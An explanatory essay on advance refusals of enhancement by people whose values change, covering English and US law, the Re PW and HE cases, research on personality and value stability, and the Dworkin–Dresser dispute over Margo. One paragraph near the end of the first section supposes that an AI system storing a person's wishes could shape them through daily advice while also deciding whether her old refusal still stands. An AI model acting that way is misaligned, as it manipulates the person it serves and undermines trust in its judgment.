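# Advance Directives, Ulysses Contracts and Refusals of Enhancement by People Who Change

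## What happens to a refusal of enhancement when the person changes?

An advance refusal is a person's decision, made while they can still decide, that others may not carry out some procedure on them later. The best-known ones concern blood transfusion, resuscitation and tube feeding. A person could also refuse enhancement this way, for instance a drug that sharpens a healthy memory or a genetic change that lengthens life. Someone who signs at thirty might live another sixty years, and in that time their convictions can shift, illness can take away their ability to decide, and medicine can develop procedures that nobody had in mind at the signing. Philosophers and lawyers have disputed since at least the 1980s, mostly with dementia in mind, whose wish should count when the earlier self and the later self want different things. ("Self" here means the same human being at a given time, with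 the values of that time, and does not imply two persons.) Unlike a blood transfusion, an enhancement may itself change what the person wants or restore their ability to decide.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancement as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. In the entry's example, surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for an uninjured one who wants a competitive advantage. Because the same technology can be used for either purpose, anyone who signs a blanket refusal of "enhancement" leaves someone else to decide which uses it covers, perhaps decades later. The distinction is already hard to draw for vaccines, which raise a healthy body's defences above their usual level but which most people consider ordinary medicine.

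A refusal is a decision not to have something done, such as a cosmetic operation. English law protects refusals strongly. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003, quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions*, 2012), Mr Justice Munby held that a competent adult may refuse any treatment for any reason or none, even if death is certain to follow. By contrast, a doctor need only take a request for treatment into account. The barrister Alex Ruck Keene points out in *Advance Decisions* (2026) that nobody can insist on a particular treatment, either at the time or in advance.

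Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, and a person who has it is "competent". *Re PW* (Mr Justice Poole, 2021) sets out the English test, under which a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise choice is not enough to show a lack of capacity. The test applies to each decision separately, so a woman with early dementia may be able to choose her meals and visitors but unable to weigh the risks of heart surgery.

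An advance directive is an instruction that a competent person gives about how others should treat them later, usually after they have lost capacity. An example is "Do not resuscitate me if I become permanently unconscious." Some directives only name a person to make decisions. In England and Wales, the binding form is the "advance decision", which can only refuse treatment. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult with capacity may make one in everyday language, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment takes effect only if it is in writing, is signed by the maker and a witness, and states that it applies even if life is at risk.

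In a Ulysses contract, a person goes further and instructs others in advance to override her own later request or refusal. It is named after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. In the usual modern example, someone with bipolar disorder asks, while well, that doctors treat her during her next manic episode even if she then objects. Psychiatrists call this form a self-binding directive.

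### Who decides once capacity has gone

Law and medical ethics have a usual order of priority for making decisions for people who have lost capacity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls the orthodox view. Suppose a widower with severe dementia develops pneumonia. If he left a directive refusing a ventilator, his doctors follow it. If he left none, the person who decides for him (the surrogate) uses substituted judgment, working out what he would have chosen from what people know of his past decisions and values. Perhaps he often told his daughters that he would never end his days on a machine. The surrogate uses best interests, meaning what would be good for the patient, only if nobody knows enough about him or if the patient has never been competent. This standard gives most weight to general goods such as comfort, freedom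 from pain and the chance of recovery.

The order rests on the view that respect for autonomy outranks concern for welfare and survives the loss of capacity. England departs from it in one respect, because the 2005 Act has no separate step of substituted judgment. Where no valid and applicable advance decision exists, the decision-maker makes a single assessment of best interests and must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have been likely to influence them. Poole cites Lady Hale's explanation that the purpose is to see matters from the patient's point of view, though the patient's wishes need not prevail.

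Lawyers first worked out the orthodox order for patients in a persistent vegetative state, who have no present wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones. But a person with dementia may still enjoy the garden and her family's visits, even if she once dreaded the condition. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that her earlier conviction should still govern her care, though this is disputed.

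### When an old refusal has a rival

All of this concerns people who cannot decide for themselves. A competent person's new decision ordinarily replaces the old one, without any weighing of the two. Poole states that an advance decision does not bind a person with capacity at all. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, she may withdraw it whenever she has capacity, without writing anything down, and even a refusal she has not withdrawn does not apply to a treatment that she can consent to herself. American law has similar rules. In Florida, a competent person may revoke a directive at any time by word, by action or by a signed document, according to the text reproduced in *Florida Health Care Surrogate and Advanced Directives Statute*, from the law firm Elder Needs Law. The Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* (2025) reports that in Delaware an agent's authority over health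 care begins only when the patient lacks capacity.

For most of a person's life, the earlier refusal isn't needed, because anyone who wants to know what the person wants can ask. The earlier and later selves conflict only if the person can no longer answer, if the earlier self tried in advance to disqualify the answer, or if there is reason to distrust how the later self came to give it. The common picture of a permanent contest between a young self and an old self is therefore misleading.

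An invented person can show where these conditions bite. Ines, at 30, signs a refusal of any alteration of her mind. Five things might happen afterwards, all of them hypothetical and some dependent on technology that may never exist:

- Case A: at 70 she is competent and asks for enhancement.
- Case B: at 80 she has dementia, which the same technology would reverse.
- Case C: she has said nothing about the refusal for forty years.
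- Case D: her original statement also contained the words "refuse me even if I ask".
- Case E: she accepted a partial enhancement, having first asked her doctors to restore her if it altered her values. It did alter them, and she now wants to stay as she is.

Case A is the easy one in law. Her request ends the refusal, and she doesn't have to explain it. She may still not get the enhancement, because a doctor is not obliged to grant her request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that where health systems treat enhancement as outside medicine, patients have no claim on professionals to provide it. This limit would apply at any age, whether or not she had signed a refusal at 30.

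Case B is much harder, and the first difficulty is the wording of the refusal. Reversing dementia treats a disease, so a refusal of "enhancement" would not obviously cover it. But Ines refused any alteration of her mind, and a cure is plainly an alteration. The dementia also altered her mind, so if she signed because she wanted her mind to stay as it was, the cure would serve that purpose even though it violates the terms of her refusal.

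English law might help here, because an advance decision does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which the person did not anticipate and which would have affected the decision. The mental health charity Mind gives recent advances in medical treatment as an example. If Ines did not think of a cure for dementia at 30, her refusal probably no longer applies and others must judge her best interests. If she considered a cure and rejected it anyway, the provision does not help. Her carers also cannot rely on it simply by pointing out that she would feel differently once ill. Ruck Keene considers that use of the provision and warns that it comes very close to replacing autonomy with paternalism.

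Ines may also do or say something relevant at 80. The nearest real case is *Re PW*. Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease, was severely anaemic after a stomach tumour bled. In 2001 she had signed a refusal of blood "under any and all circumstances". A geriatrician asked her whether she would accept a transfusion to save her life, and she said yes, if the blood was clean. Half an hour later she refused, and said that she had made her peace with Jehovah. The doctor first concluded that the second conversation showed capacity. He changed his mind after reflection, because the refusal now seemed to him a recited formula, while the earlier acceptance seemed to show some thought. Poole, who heard the case by telephone through the night, found that she lacked capacity, that her advance decision was no longer valid, and that a transfusion was in her best interests.

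The legal ground was that a refusal lapses if the person who made it has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision. On the judge's reading, which Ruck Keene sets out, this can include spoken words and things done after the person has lost capacity, and wavering may be enough. That reading is open to argument. In an earlier case, another judge remarked in passing that a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment would not have undone a valid refusal. A narrower reading of the statute would count only what a person did while still competent. Mrs W's refusal would then have stood, unless something she did while competent had already undone it. Ines's refusal might also stand, even if she reached for the cure.

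In case B, the intervention Ines refused would restore her competence, whereas in dementia care and most of the philosophical examples nothing can restore it. If the doctors obey the refusal, Ines can never again tell anyone what she thinks of it. If they override it, she will be competent to thank or condemn them, and she may say that they did the one thing she had forbidden.

On case C, Ruck Keene confirms that English law does not require an advance decision to be renewed, so in theory one can run indefinitely. Official guidance nevertheless warns that a decision made long beforehand may raise doubts, and advises regular review. While Ines is competent, nobody needs to rely on her silence, because anybody can ask her. Her silence becomes important when case C is combined with case B. She might have said nothing for forty years because her conviction was so settled that she saw no need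 to repeat it, or equally because she forgot the refusal. Mrs W appointed her four children as attorneys in 2020 but never mentioned her refusal to them, and the court had no evidence that she remembered making it.

In case D Ines has written herself a Ulysses contract, and an English court would disregard the words meant to bind her later. 39 Essex Chambers report Munby's summary in *HE* that a directive is "inherently revocable" and that even a self-imposed limit on revoking it is void. The woman in that case had made a refusal of blood that was meant to be irrevocable, based on her faith as a Jehovah's Witness, but had since converted to Islam. According to Ruck Keene, the 2005 Act has the same effect: a person cannot bind others to ignore her later contrary behaviour, and a court could strike out a sentence that tried to do so and leave the rest standing.

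Some American law is more permissive. The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023, a model statute that states may adopt, allows what the Hawaii House of Representatives describes as a "Ulysses clause" in a mental health directive, by which a person gives up the power to revoke it during a psychiatric or psychological event. That clause is for an episode of illness, whereas Ines wants her sentence to bind her at 70, even when she is in good health and can explain her reasons. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) describes the general difficulty that people who bind their future selves remove an option those selves would have chosen. This looks like a loss of autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self in turn, but an exercise of it if autonomy belongs to the whole life.

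Case E is the strangest because the procedure itself changes Ines's mind. English law would give her earlier request for restoration no force at all, because an advance decision cannot request treatment and the altered Ines has capacity and refuses. But it is unclear how much her refusal shows. Pettigrew imagines a man firmly against adopting a child, whose government manipulates him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. His later approval does not seem to make the manipulation acceptable, because the manipulation produced it.

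Ines consented, and nobody tricked her. But she would probably be content with her new values whether or not the change was good, so her contentment is little evidence that it was. If her old values were restored, she would presumably be grateful, but that gratitude would be open to the same doubt because the restoration would have caused it. Such changes are common in ordinary life. Pettigrew mentions recruits who join the police expecting to become more conformist, and people who know that parenthood will change what they care about. Few would want to change them back. Ines's case differs because she made her consent conditional, and her doctors went ahead knowing the condition.

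Someone or something has to keep Ines's statement through all of this. Mrs W's refusal sat on a register of advance directives for twenty years, unknown to her children, until a junior doctor made enquiries. An AI system charged with carrying out a person's wishes could in principle keep an instruction long after her doctors had retired and her relatives had died, and produce it when it was needed. Unlike a register, it might also talk to Ines every day, and what it told her could change what she wanted. If she asked for enhancement at 70 after decades of its advice, it would be hard to tell how far its influence had shaped her request, and the same system would be deciding whether her old refusal still stood.

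## How much do people change over decades, and do they expect it?

Ines signs a refusal at 30 and asks for enhancement at 70. Psychologists have followed real people for forty years or longer, but they have mostly measured personality (a person's characteristic patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour) and less often the values and wishes that a refusal expresses.

Researchers measure change in two ways. Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their places relative to one another. If it is high, the most conscientious pupils in a class will tend to be the most conscientious of the group in old age. It is expressed as a correlation, where 1 means that everyone kept their place and 0 means that early scores do not help predict later ones. Mean-level change is the change in the group's average. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the average would change but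 the rank order would not. If half became bolder and half more timid, the average might stay the same even though everyone had changed.

### Personality from school to old age

The longest study of rank order began in Scotland in 1950, when teachers rated 1,208 pupils aged about 14 on self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and the desire to excel. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced the survivors and recruited 174 of them. At 77 they rated themselves on the same six traits, and each asked a spouse, relative or friend to rate them too.

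The two sets of ratings, 63 years apart, were almost uncorrelated. The strongest positive correlation was .12, for stability of moods, and it could easily have arisen by chance. When the researchers combined the six items into one score, which they called dependability, the correlation was slightly below zero. A more elaborate statistical model, which allowed for the habits of each kind of rater, gave estimates of .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness. Only the estimate for moods was statistically significant, and the model relied on strong assumptions about cause and effect.

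These results probably exaggerate how much the pupils changed. A single question measured each characteristic, and teachers tended to give cleverer children higher marks. Even at 77, people's ratings of themselves agreed only moderately with those of someone who knew them well (correlations of .26 to .48), so a teacher's rating could never have matched a later one closely. The people who came back were also brighter and more dependable than the original group, and a stable order is harder to detect among similar people. But researchers in Hawaii also started from teachers' ratings and found more stability than the Scottish team, so the use of teachers' ratings can't fully explain the Scottish results.

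Several earlier studies, which Harris and colleagues review, covered shorter stretches of life:

| Group | Ages compared | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish pupils | 14 and 77 | −.14 to .12 |
| Hawaiian pupils | 6–12 and about 40 years later | .00 to .29 |
| Children in a 50-year study | 5–7 and 55–62 | .16 to .38 |
| Harvard graduates | about 22 and about 67 | .19 to .38 |
| Middle-aged men | middle age and 77 | .28 to .74 |

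The Harvard study is the closest to Ines's situation. Its highest correlation, .38, was for openness to new experience, so openness at 22 accounted for about 14 per cent of the differences in openness at 67. The rankings of men first tested in middle age were much more stable over thirty years. A person who signs a refusal at 50 is therefore likely to resemble their later self more than someone who signs at 20 does, and someone who signs at 30 presumably falls in between. But these figures all describe groups, so nobody can tell from them whether a particular signatory will change.

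Much more data is available on average trait levels. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They estimated how the "Big Five", the standard set of traits in personality research, change between the ages of 15 and 90. Average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread within a population), openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40. Conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. These shifts are moderate for a 75-year span, and many 90-year-olds would still score higher on extraversion than many 15-year-olds.

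The same researchers asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. Participants rated all five personality traits among the seven most stable, changing less than things like income and self-esteem, but in the surveys the traits changed about as much as most of the others. The paper's title claims slightly more than this comparison supports. Participants answered on a scale from "not at all" to "a lot", which has no units, so the comparison shows that people underrate change in personality relative to change in other things, but not whether they underrate it in absolute terms.

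### Values and convictions

A refusal of enhancement depends more on conviction than on temperament. Someone can become quieter and more conscientious over forty years without ever doubting that altering a human mind is wrong. Evidence about how convictions change would therefore be more useful than evidence about temperament, but there is less of it.

In the surveys, the importance people gave religion rose by 0.35 standard deviations between the ages of 15 and 90. Of the 32 characteristics that Wright and colleagues tracked on a numerical scale, it changed the least from year to year. This may suggest that religious refusals, such as the refusals of blood described earlier, rest on fairly stable beliefs. But the figure is an average, so one person's loss of faith can cancel out another's gain. The conversion of the woman who left the Jehovah's Witnesses for Islam after signing a refusal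 of blood would hardly affect it.

Psychologists often study values using Shalom Schwartz's model, in which "openness" values, such as adventure and a varied life, compete with "conservation" values, such as obedience and respect for tradition. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020) reviews research in which older people gave more weight to conservation and less to openness than younger people did. Some of that difference may reflect their generation rather than their age. If refusing enhancement goes with valuing tradition, which is only a guess, growing older would tend to strengthen a refusal. The usual worry that someone will refuse rashly when young and later regret it would then apply to fewer people than one might suppose.

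Foad and colleagues ran four studies of how people see their own values over time. In the first, 124 British undergraduates rated how important various values had been to them in the past, were now and would be in the future. The students expected to care more about both helping others and gaining wealth and influence, although people who come to care more about one of these usually come to care less about the other. They also expected openness to become more important to them, whereas research on age points to a decline. The students therefore expected to change but overlooked the trade-offs. The fourth study, which included older participants, gave some sign that older people are more aware of them.

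### The end of history illusion

Other research suggests that people expect too little change in themselves. In 2013 the psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson described the "end of history illusion", in which people report having changed more over the last ten years than they expect to change over the next ten. They found it for both personality and values. In the values study, as Foad and colleagues describe it, some participants reported how much ten basic values had changed over the past ten years, others predicted how much the same values would change over the next ten, and the reported changes were larger than the predicted ones. The gap was probably modest, since Foad and colleagues relied on this work when they assumed a small-to-medium effect in planning their own research.

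Anyone who signs a lifelong refusal at 30 is predicting how much their values will change. If the illusion is real, people will sign too readily, because they take their present convictions to be final. But the study of values compared one group's memories with another group's predictions, and checked neither against what happened. The same gap would appear if people predicted the future well but exaggerated how different they used to be. People who like to think of life as progress might remember their younger selves as shallower and more timid than they were. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record people's values, ask them to predict how those values will change, and measure again ten years later.

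Pride may also contribute to the asymmetry, which *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* treats as varying between cultures. The paper considers whether British people are motivated to believe that they have improved greatly and are now at their best, which would leave them little room to improve further.

Another possibility is that the participants were right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 rated themselves as more open and more extraverted than ten years before, and expected to be about the same ten years later. The paper notes that this fits an earlier analysis in which openness rises until adolescence and then levels off until old age. The expectation was also close to the figures of Wright and colleagues, in which extraversion falls by only about a tenth of a standard deviation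 per decade. But average extraversion in those surveys mostly declines from age 15 onwards, so a remembered rise would be at least partly mistaken.

Asking people to rate their future selves can also miss change that they expect. Suppose Ines expects her views on enhancement to shift but doesn't know in which direction. Her best single guess about her view at 70 is the one she holds now, so a researcher who compared her current and predicted ratings would conclude that she expected no change. To find out what she expects, the researcher would also have to ask how sure she is of her guess.

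The students in Foad and colleagues' first study showed the illusion only in part. They thought their concern for others had grown more in the past than it would in the future, as the illusion predicts, but they expected the rise for wealth and power, and for openness, to continue at much the same pace. Because they could imagine any "past" and "future" they liked, their answers don't directly test the ten-year version.

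### How stable are wishes about treatment?

Medical researchers have studied something closer to an advance refusal: whether people give the same answers about life-sustaining treatment when asked again later. A typical question describes an illness and asks which treatments the person would want. Wittink, Morales and colleagues (2008), in *Stability of Preferences for End of Life Treatment After 3 Years*, surveyed 818 physicians, whose average age was 69, in 1999 and again three years later. According to a summary from the medical publisher NEJM, the physicians had to imagine irreversible brain damage that left them unable to recognise anyone but might not kill them for a long time. Few people can be better informed about such a choice, but the physicians still had to answer while in a very different state of health from the one they were imagining.

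Older people who are not gravely ill mostly seem to keep their preferences about life-sustaining treatment. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment (2013)* reports on 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, who considered six illness scenarios twice, 18 months apart. Of these, 86 per cent kept their preferences. Falling ill and losing a relative were both linked to change, while age, sex and marital status were not. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, compared surveys of older Americans from 2012 and 2018 and found that preferences were stable. National figures can hide individual changes, however, because changes in opposite directions offset each other.

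The wish to live longer may be less stable than other wishes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked what mattered to frail older people over 24 weeks. At least 80 per cent gave consistent answers about comfort, independence and three other aims, but only 61 per cent did so about extending life. People's views on life-extending enhancements could be similarly unstable, although a frail patient considering a few more months faces a very different choice from a healthy adult considering extra decades.

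Change is most common among the seriously ill. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Patients' broad goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain, were no steadier than their choices about particular treatments, so writing a directive in general terms may not make it last longer. Earlier reviews, including Auriemma and colleagues (2014), had supported the conclusion that preferences are largely stable. Murali and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the older studies, which asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

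Part of the difference, however, comes from how the newer review counts. It treats a patient as unstable if they gave a different answer even once, and the studies asked between two and seven times. If patients' wishes never changed but tiredness or a misread question led them to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in ten, 18 per cent would appear to have changed their minds when asked twice, and 52 per cent when asked seven times. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. The true rate of lasting change is therefore likely to be lower than the headline figure, although a few of the studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which lowered their reported rates of change.

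Some of the changes were related to events in the patients' lives, so they were not all random. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and those who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards preferring comfort over living longer. In one trial, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards wanting aggressive treatment. A new wish can evidently come from better knowledge of an illness, from despair or from a mistake, and a record of the change alone is not enough to tell which.

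Murali and colleagues cite the 2014 review as linking earlier planning with more stable wishes, but their own review doesn't support this. Of the two studies that looked at patients who already had a plan, one found no connection and the other found that these patients were more likely to change their minds about where they wanted to die. In the trials that provided planning between rounds of questions, the planning made no significant difference to stability. Even if people with directives did turn out to have steadier wishes, writing the directive might not be the cause, since people with firm views are presumably the most likely to write one.

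*Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 studies and found hardly any work on people over 80. It also notes that existing evidence does not establish how often a recorded wish needs review.

### Changing without noticing

The rule that a competent person can withdraw a refusal at any time protects people who know they have changed their minds. Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus, psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, found that many people change their minds without realizing it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*, they asked 401 people over 65 whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation and tube feeding if seriously ill, and a year later asked them to recall their answers. About a third had changed their minds, and most of these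 people, roughly a sixth or more of all participants, believed their wishes were the same as before.

Mood can contribute to such errors. For *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions* (2011), the psychologist Stefanie Sharman put participants into a good or a bad mood and asked whether they would accept or refuse treatments such as tube feeding during a coma. Four weeks later she put them into the same mood or the opposite one and asked again. A bad mood encouraged people to change their decisions and was associated with false memories of what they had decided. The moods were artificial and the illnesses imaginary, but people often make directives soon after a diagnosis or a funeral.

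This suggests another reason for Ines's forty years of silence, besides settled conviction and forgetting. She might remember that the refusal exists but wrongly believe that it says what she now thinks. Asking her whether she stands by it would not reveal the mistake unless somebody first read her the words.

If the end of history illusion comes from faulty memory, people must be exaggerating how much they have changed. Most of the people who changed their minds in Ditto and Loftus's study made the opposite mistake and falsely remembered their earlier choices as more like their present ones. If people also misremember a decade of change this way, the real gap between past change and predicted change would be wider than Quoidbach and his colleagues measured. They may not, though, because an answer about a feeding tube is easy to forget, while most people have told the story of how they have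 changed since their twenties many times.

### Wishes about enhancement

No study has followed people's wishes about radical enhancement over time, and the findings on medical treatment may not carry over. A patient who refuses a ventilator is usually thinking about how a life should end, and later illness tests that view. Someone who refuses a sharper memory or a longer life is deciding how a healthy life should go on. Ines might change her mind, for example, after watching her friends accept the procedure and seeing how they fared, and the research on dying patients has no close parallel to that experience.

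No study covers more than one ordinary lifespan. The Scottish research comes nearest, spanning 63 years in the lives of people born in 1936. Its results may not hold for someone who expects enhancement to let them live to 150. Harris and colleagues note that people resemble their earlier selves less as the interval grows, which suggests that a refusal signed at 30 would fit the person who signed it very poorly after a century. They also note that personality becomes steadier from year to year through adulthood. If that continued, most of the change might already be over by 60. Nobody has lived long enough for researchers to find out which tendency would have the larger effect, and an enhancement that altered the brain could disrupt both.

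## Should the earlier wish govern when the person can no longer decide?

If Ines develops dementia, she may give no answer, or an unreliable one, when asked whether she still stands by her refusal. Her earlier refusal could then determine what happens to her. Philosophers have argued about such situations for more than thirty years using the case of Margo, a contented woman with Alzheimer's disease.

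### Margo, real and imagined

Andrew Firlik met Margo as a medical student and wrote about her in 1991, and Carter (2022) retells his account in *Advance Directives*. Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. Dale, in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, adds that she had fallen ill fairly young and had almost no physical problems. Firlik left out the early stages of her illness, which may have been frightening.

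In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she then caught pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure. Her doctors would have to choose between following the directive and treating her because she evidently enjoyed her life.

Some later writers treat the imagined directive as real. Dale even argues that Margo probably knew, when she signed, that people with dementia can enjoy their lives. Shelton and Geppert, in *Advance directives in dementia care*, also report her earlier wishes as fact. Because the directive is imagined, nobody can look up what Margo knew or why she refused, and much of the dispute depends on both. Firlik did see that Margo was happy, and Carter infers from this that she had a stable preference for going on living. Perhaps she did, but a person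 can enjoy each day without having any idea of a future, and so without wanting one.

### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

Dworkin set out the first of his two arguments in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), some years before he wrote about Margo. He asked why anyone should respect a choice that seems bad for the person making it. He rejected what he called the evidentiary view, which says the reason is that people usually know their own interests best. On that view, a person with severe dementia would have no claim to make her own choices. Her old directive would carry little weight either, since people are poor judges of what would suit them in circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin objected that we also respect choices that people don't claim are in their own interests. Competent people may smoke while agreeing that they shouldn't, or give up treatment they need so that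 someone else can have it.

Dworkin preferred the "integrity view", on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own values and character. From there he argued in four steps:

1. The right to autonomy protects a general capacity to direct one's life by a reasonably coherent set of values.
2. A person with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so her present choices lack the authority of autonomous ones, however firmly she expresses them. Others still owe her care in her best interests.
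3. When she signed her directive she had the capacity, and she used it to decide what shape her whole life should have.
4. Her decision therefore stands, unless she changed her mind while she was still competent.

Dworkin called this lasting authority "precedent autonomy". The capacity he had in mind is broader than the one English courts test. A woman who can't follow the risks of an operation may still run her life by her values. Dworkin would respect the choices of someone with mild dementia if they were about as stable and in character as other people's.

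One objection to following the earlier wish is that respecting someone's autonomy normally means respecting what they want now. Dworkin answered with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood and then, after an accident, begs for a transfusion. He argued that doctors should give it if the man is competent when he begs, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow, but should withhold it if the accident has deranged him and he will be appalled once he recovers. Since he would regret the transfusion in both cases, Dworkin concluded that the loss of capacity makes the difference, and that a plea made while deranged cannot cancel a decision made while competent.

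This pair of cases shows that future regret is not enough to justify overriding a plea. It doesn't show that incapacity alone is enough, because the deranged Witness is incapacitated and will also regret the transfusion. Margo will never recover, so she will never reproach anyone for giving her antibiotics. The cases therefore don't settle what to do about her. Carter agrees with Dworkin about the deranged Witness but would still treat Margo.

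For Dworkin, precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision, made with the patient's present circumstances in view. Relatives who argue that she would have hated living like this are offering evidence about her best interests, not reporting an exercise of her autonomy. He therefore gave substituted judgment less authority than the orthodox view does, and he accepted that precedent autonomy does not apply to the great majority of people with dementia, who never made such a decision. If a patient did decide to refuse life-prolonging care, he concluded that her autonomy requires others to deny it even if she now pleads for it, which he admitted was austere. He allowed that people might find themselves unable to do this, or have other good reasons not to, but held that they would then be violating her autonomy.

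### Dworkin's argument from beneficence

In *Life's Dominion* Dworkin also denied that letting Margo die would be bad for her. As Carter explains, he divided a person's interests into two kinds. Experiential interests are interests in doing things because one likes the experience. Critical interests are interests in what makes a life better, whether or not it feels pleasant. Dale illustrates critical interests with parents who go without sleep to raise their children and athletes who put up with pain to win.

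Dworkin thought that a person's best interests depend mainly on her critical interests, because these concern the success of her life as a whole. Margo can no longer form an opinion about that, but he held that she still has the critical interests she formed earlier, since a life can go well or badly in ways that the person living it doesn't notice. If she believed that ending in dementia would spoil her life, then prolonging her life with dementia harms her, even though she enjoys every day of it. Respect for her autonomy and concern for her welfare would then both favour following the directive.

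The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* defends a similar idea, that living longer can make a life worse, even without suffering. A reader might likewise think that a novel would be better without its last fifty pages, even if each is pleasant enough.

Even some people who might follow the directive disagree with *Life's Dominion* on this point. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* defends the traditional view that autonomy and beneficence can conflict in such cases. On this view, respect for Margo's autonomy might require a doctor to withhold the antibiotics, but the doctor could not then take comfort in thinking that dying was good for her.

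### Dresser's objections

The law professor Rebecca Dresser has criticised the authority of advance directives since the 1980s. She argues, among other things, that people sign them with little understanding of what they are deciding. In a lecture reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, she said that people making a directive may not envision how they would experience life with dementia, when they will no longer have their present concerns. She also noted that directives are often brief and lack specific advice.

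Dworkin had already conceded that people judge badly what would be good for them in unfamiliar circumstances. But on the integrity view, the directive's authority doesn't come from being an accurate forecast. Dale adds that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that someone might put her critical interests first whatever dementia felt like.

How well this reply works depends on why the person refused. If Margo had written that dementia would make her miserable, her happiness would have proved that prediction wrong. It would not have undermined a statement that she didn't want to end her life that way even if she was happy. Doctors with only a brief directive may be unable to tell which reason a person had. Many people presumably have both, because someone who finds the prospect of dementia degrading is also likely to expect to be miserable.

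Dresser also objects that a treatment decision can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier wishes came to nothing, but no decision made today can change that, so her doctors should ask what would be best for her from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a defender of Dworkin would reply. Some past interests do lapse, and nobody would give an adult the dolls she loved at six if she could no longer enjoy them. But a sailor who cared about his wooden boat wanted the boat itself to survive, not just the pleasure of looking at it, so someone who looks after it when he is dead is still doing what he wanted, for his sake. On Dworkin's view, doctors can similarly spare Margo the ending she dreaded, even though she no longer dreads it. He also held that avoiding that ending remains her most important interest as long as she is still the same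 person, though some philosophers deny that she is.

The boat is a good example of a past interest that people can still serve, but it leaves out the difficulty in Margo's case. Margo is enjoying her life and would lose it if others followed her directive, whereas the sailor is already dead and loses nothing when they preserve the boat.

Dresser's concern for the patient as she is now has most force here. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In her Virginia lecture, she asked whether the values of reasonable healthy people should influence decisions about someone with moderate dementia who isn't concerned about dignity and seems all right with her life. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a more extreme view, that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects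 the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

Dworkin accepted that Margo has present interests, but he thought they were experiential and that her critical interests outweighed them. Carter reports that Dresser doubts people's interests divide so neatly, since many people take life one day at a time and can't separate their projects from their pleasures. A woman who has gardened for forty years may do it both for enjoyment and because it is part of who she is. If she still gardens happily with dementia, it is hard to say that only her experiential interests are involved.

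The ranking is also open to question. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and is a party to the dispute, argues there that a period of senility at the end of an otherwise successful life can do only limited damage to that life, while the patient's survival is at stake. She concludes that in a case like Margo's, the interest in survival should outweigh even a serious earlier wish. Dworkin could reply that only the person whose life it is can say how much damage the senility would do, and that some people would rather lose several good years than have their children remember them as senile.

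The conflict is starker when a directive refuses food. Shelton and Geppert point to the ethical problem of expecting carers not to feed a hungry patient with dementia. A doctor can withhold antibiotics from Margo without refusing anything she asks for, but a carer who withholds food may have to refuse her requests several times a day. Shelton and Geppert have tried to provide practical guidelines on food and nutrition, but they have still been drawn into the philosophical dispute. In a 2025 reply, they reject Menzel's complaint that they failed to address the situations central to the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser.

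### Is it enough to value something, or to choose?

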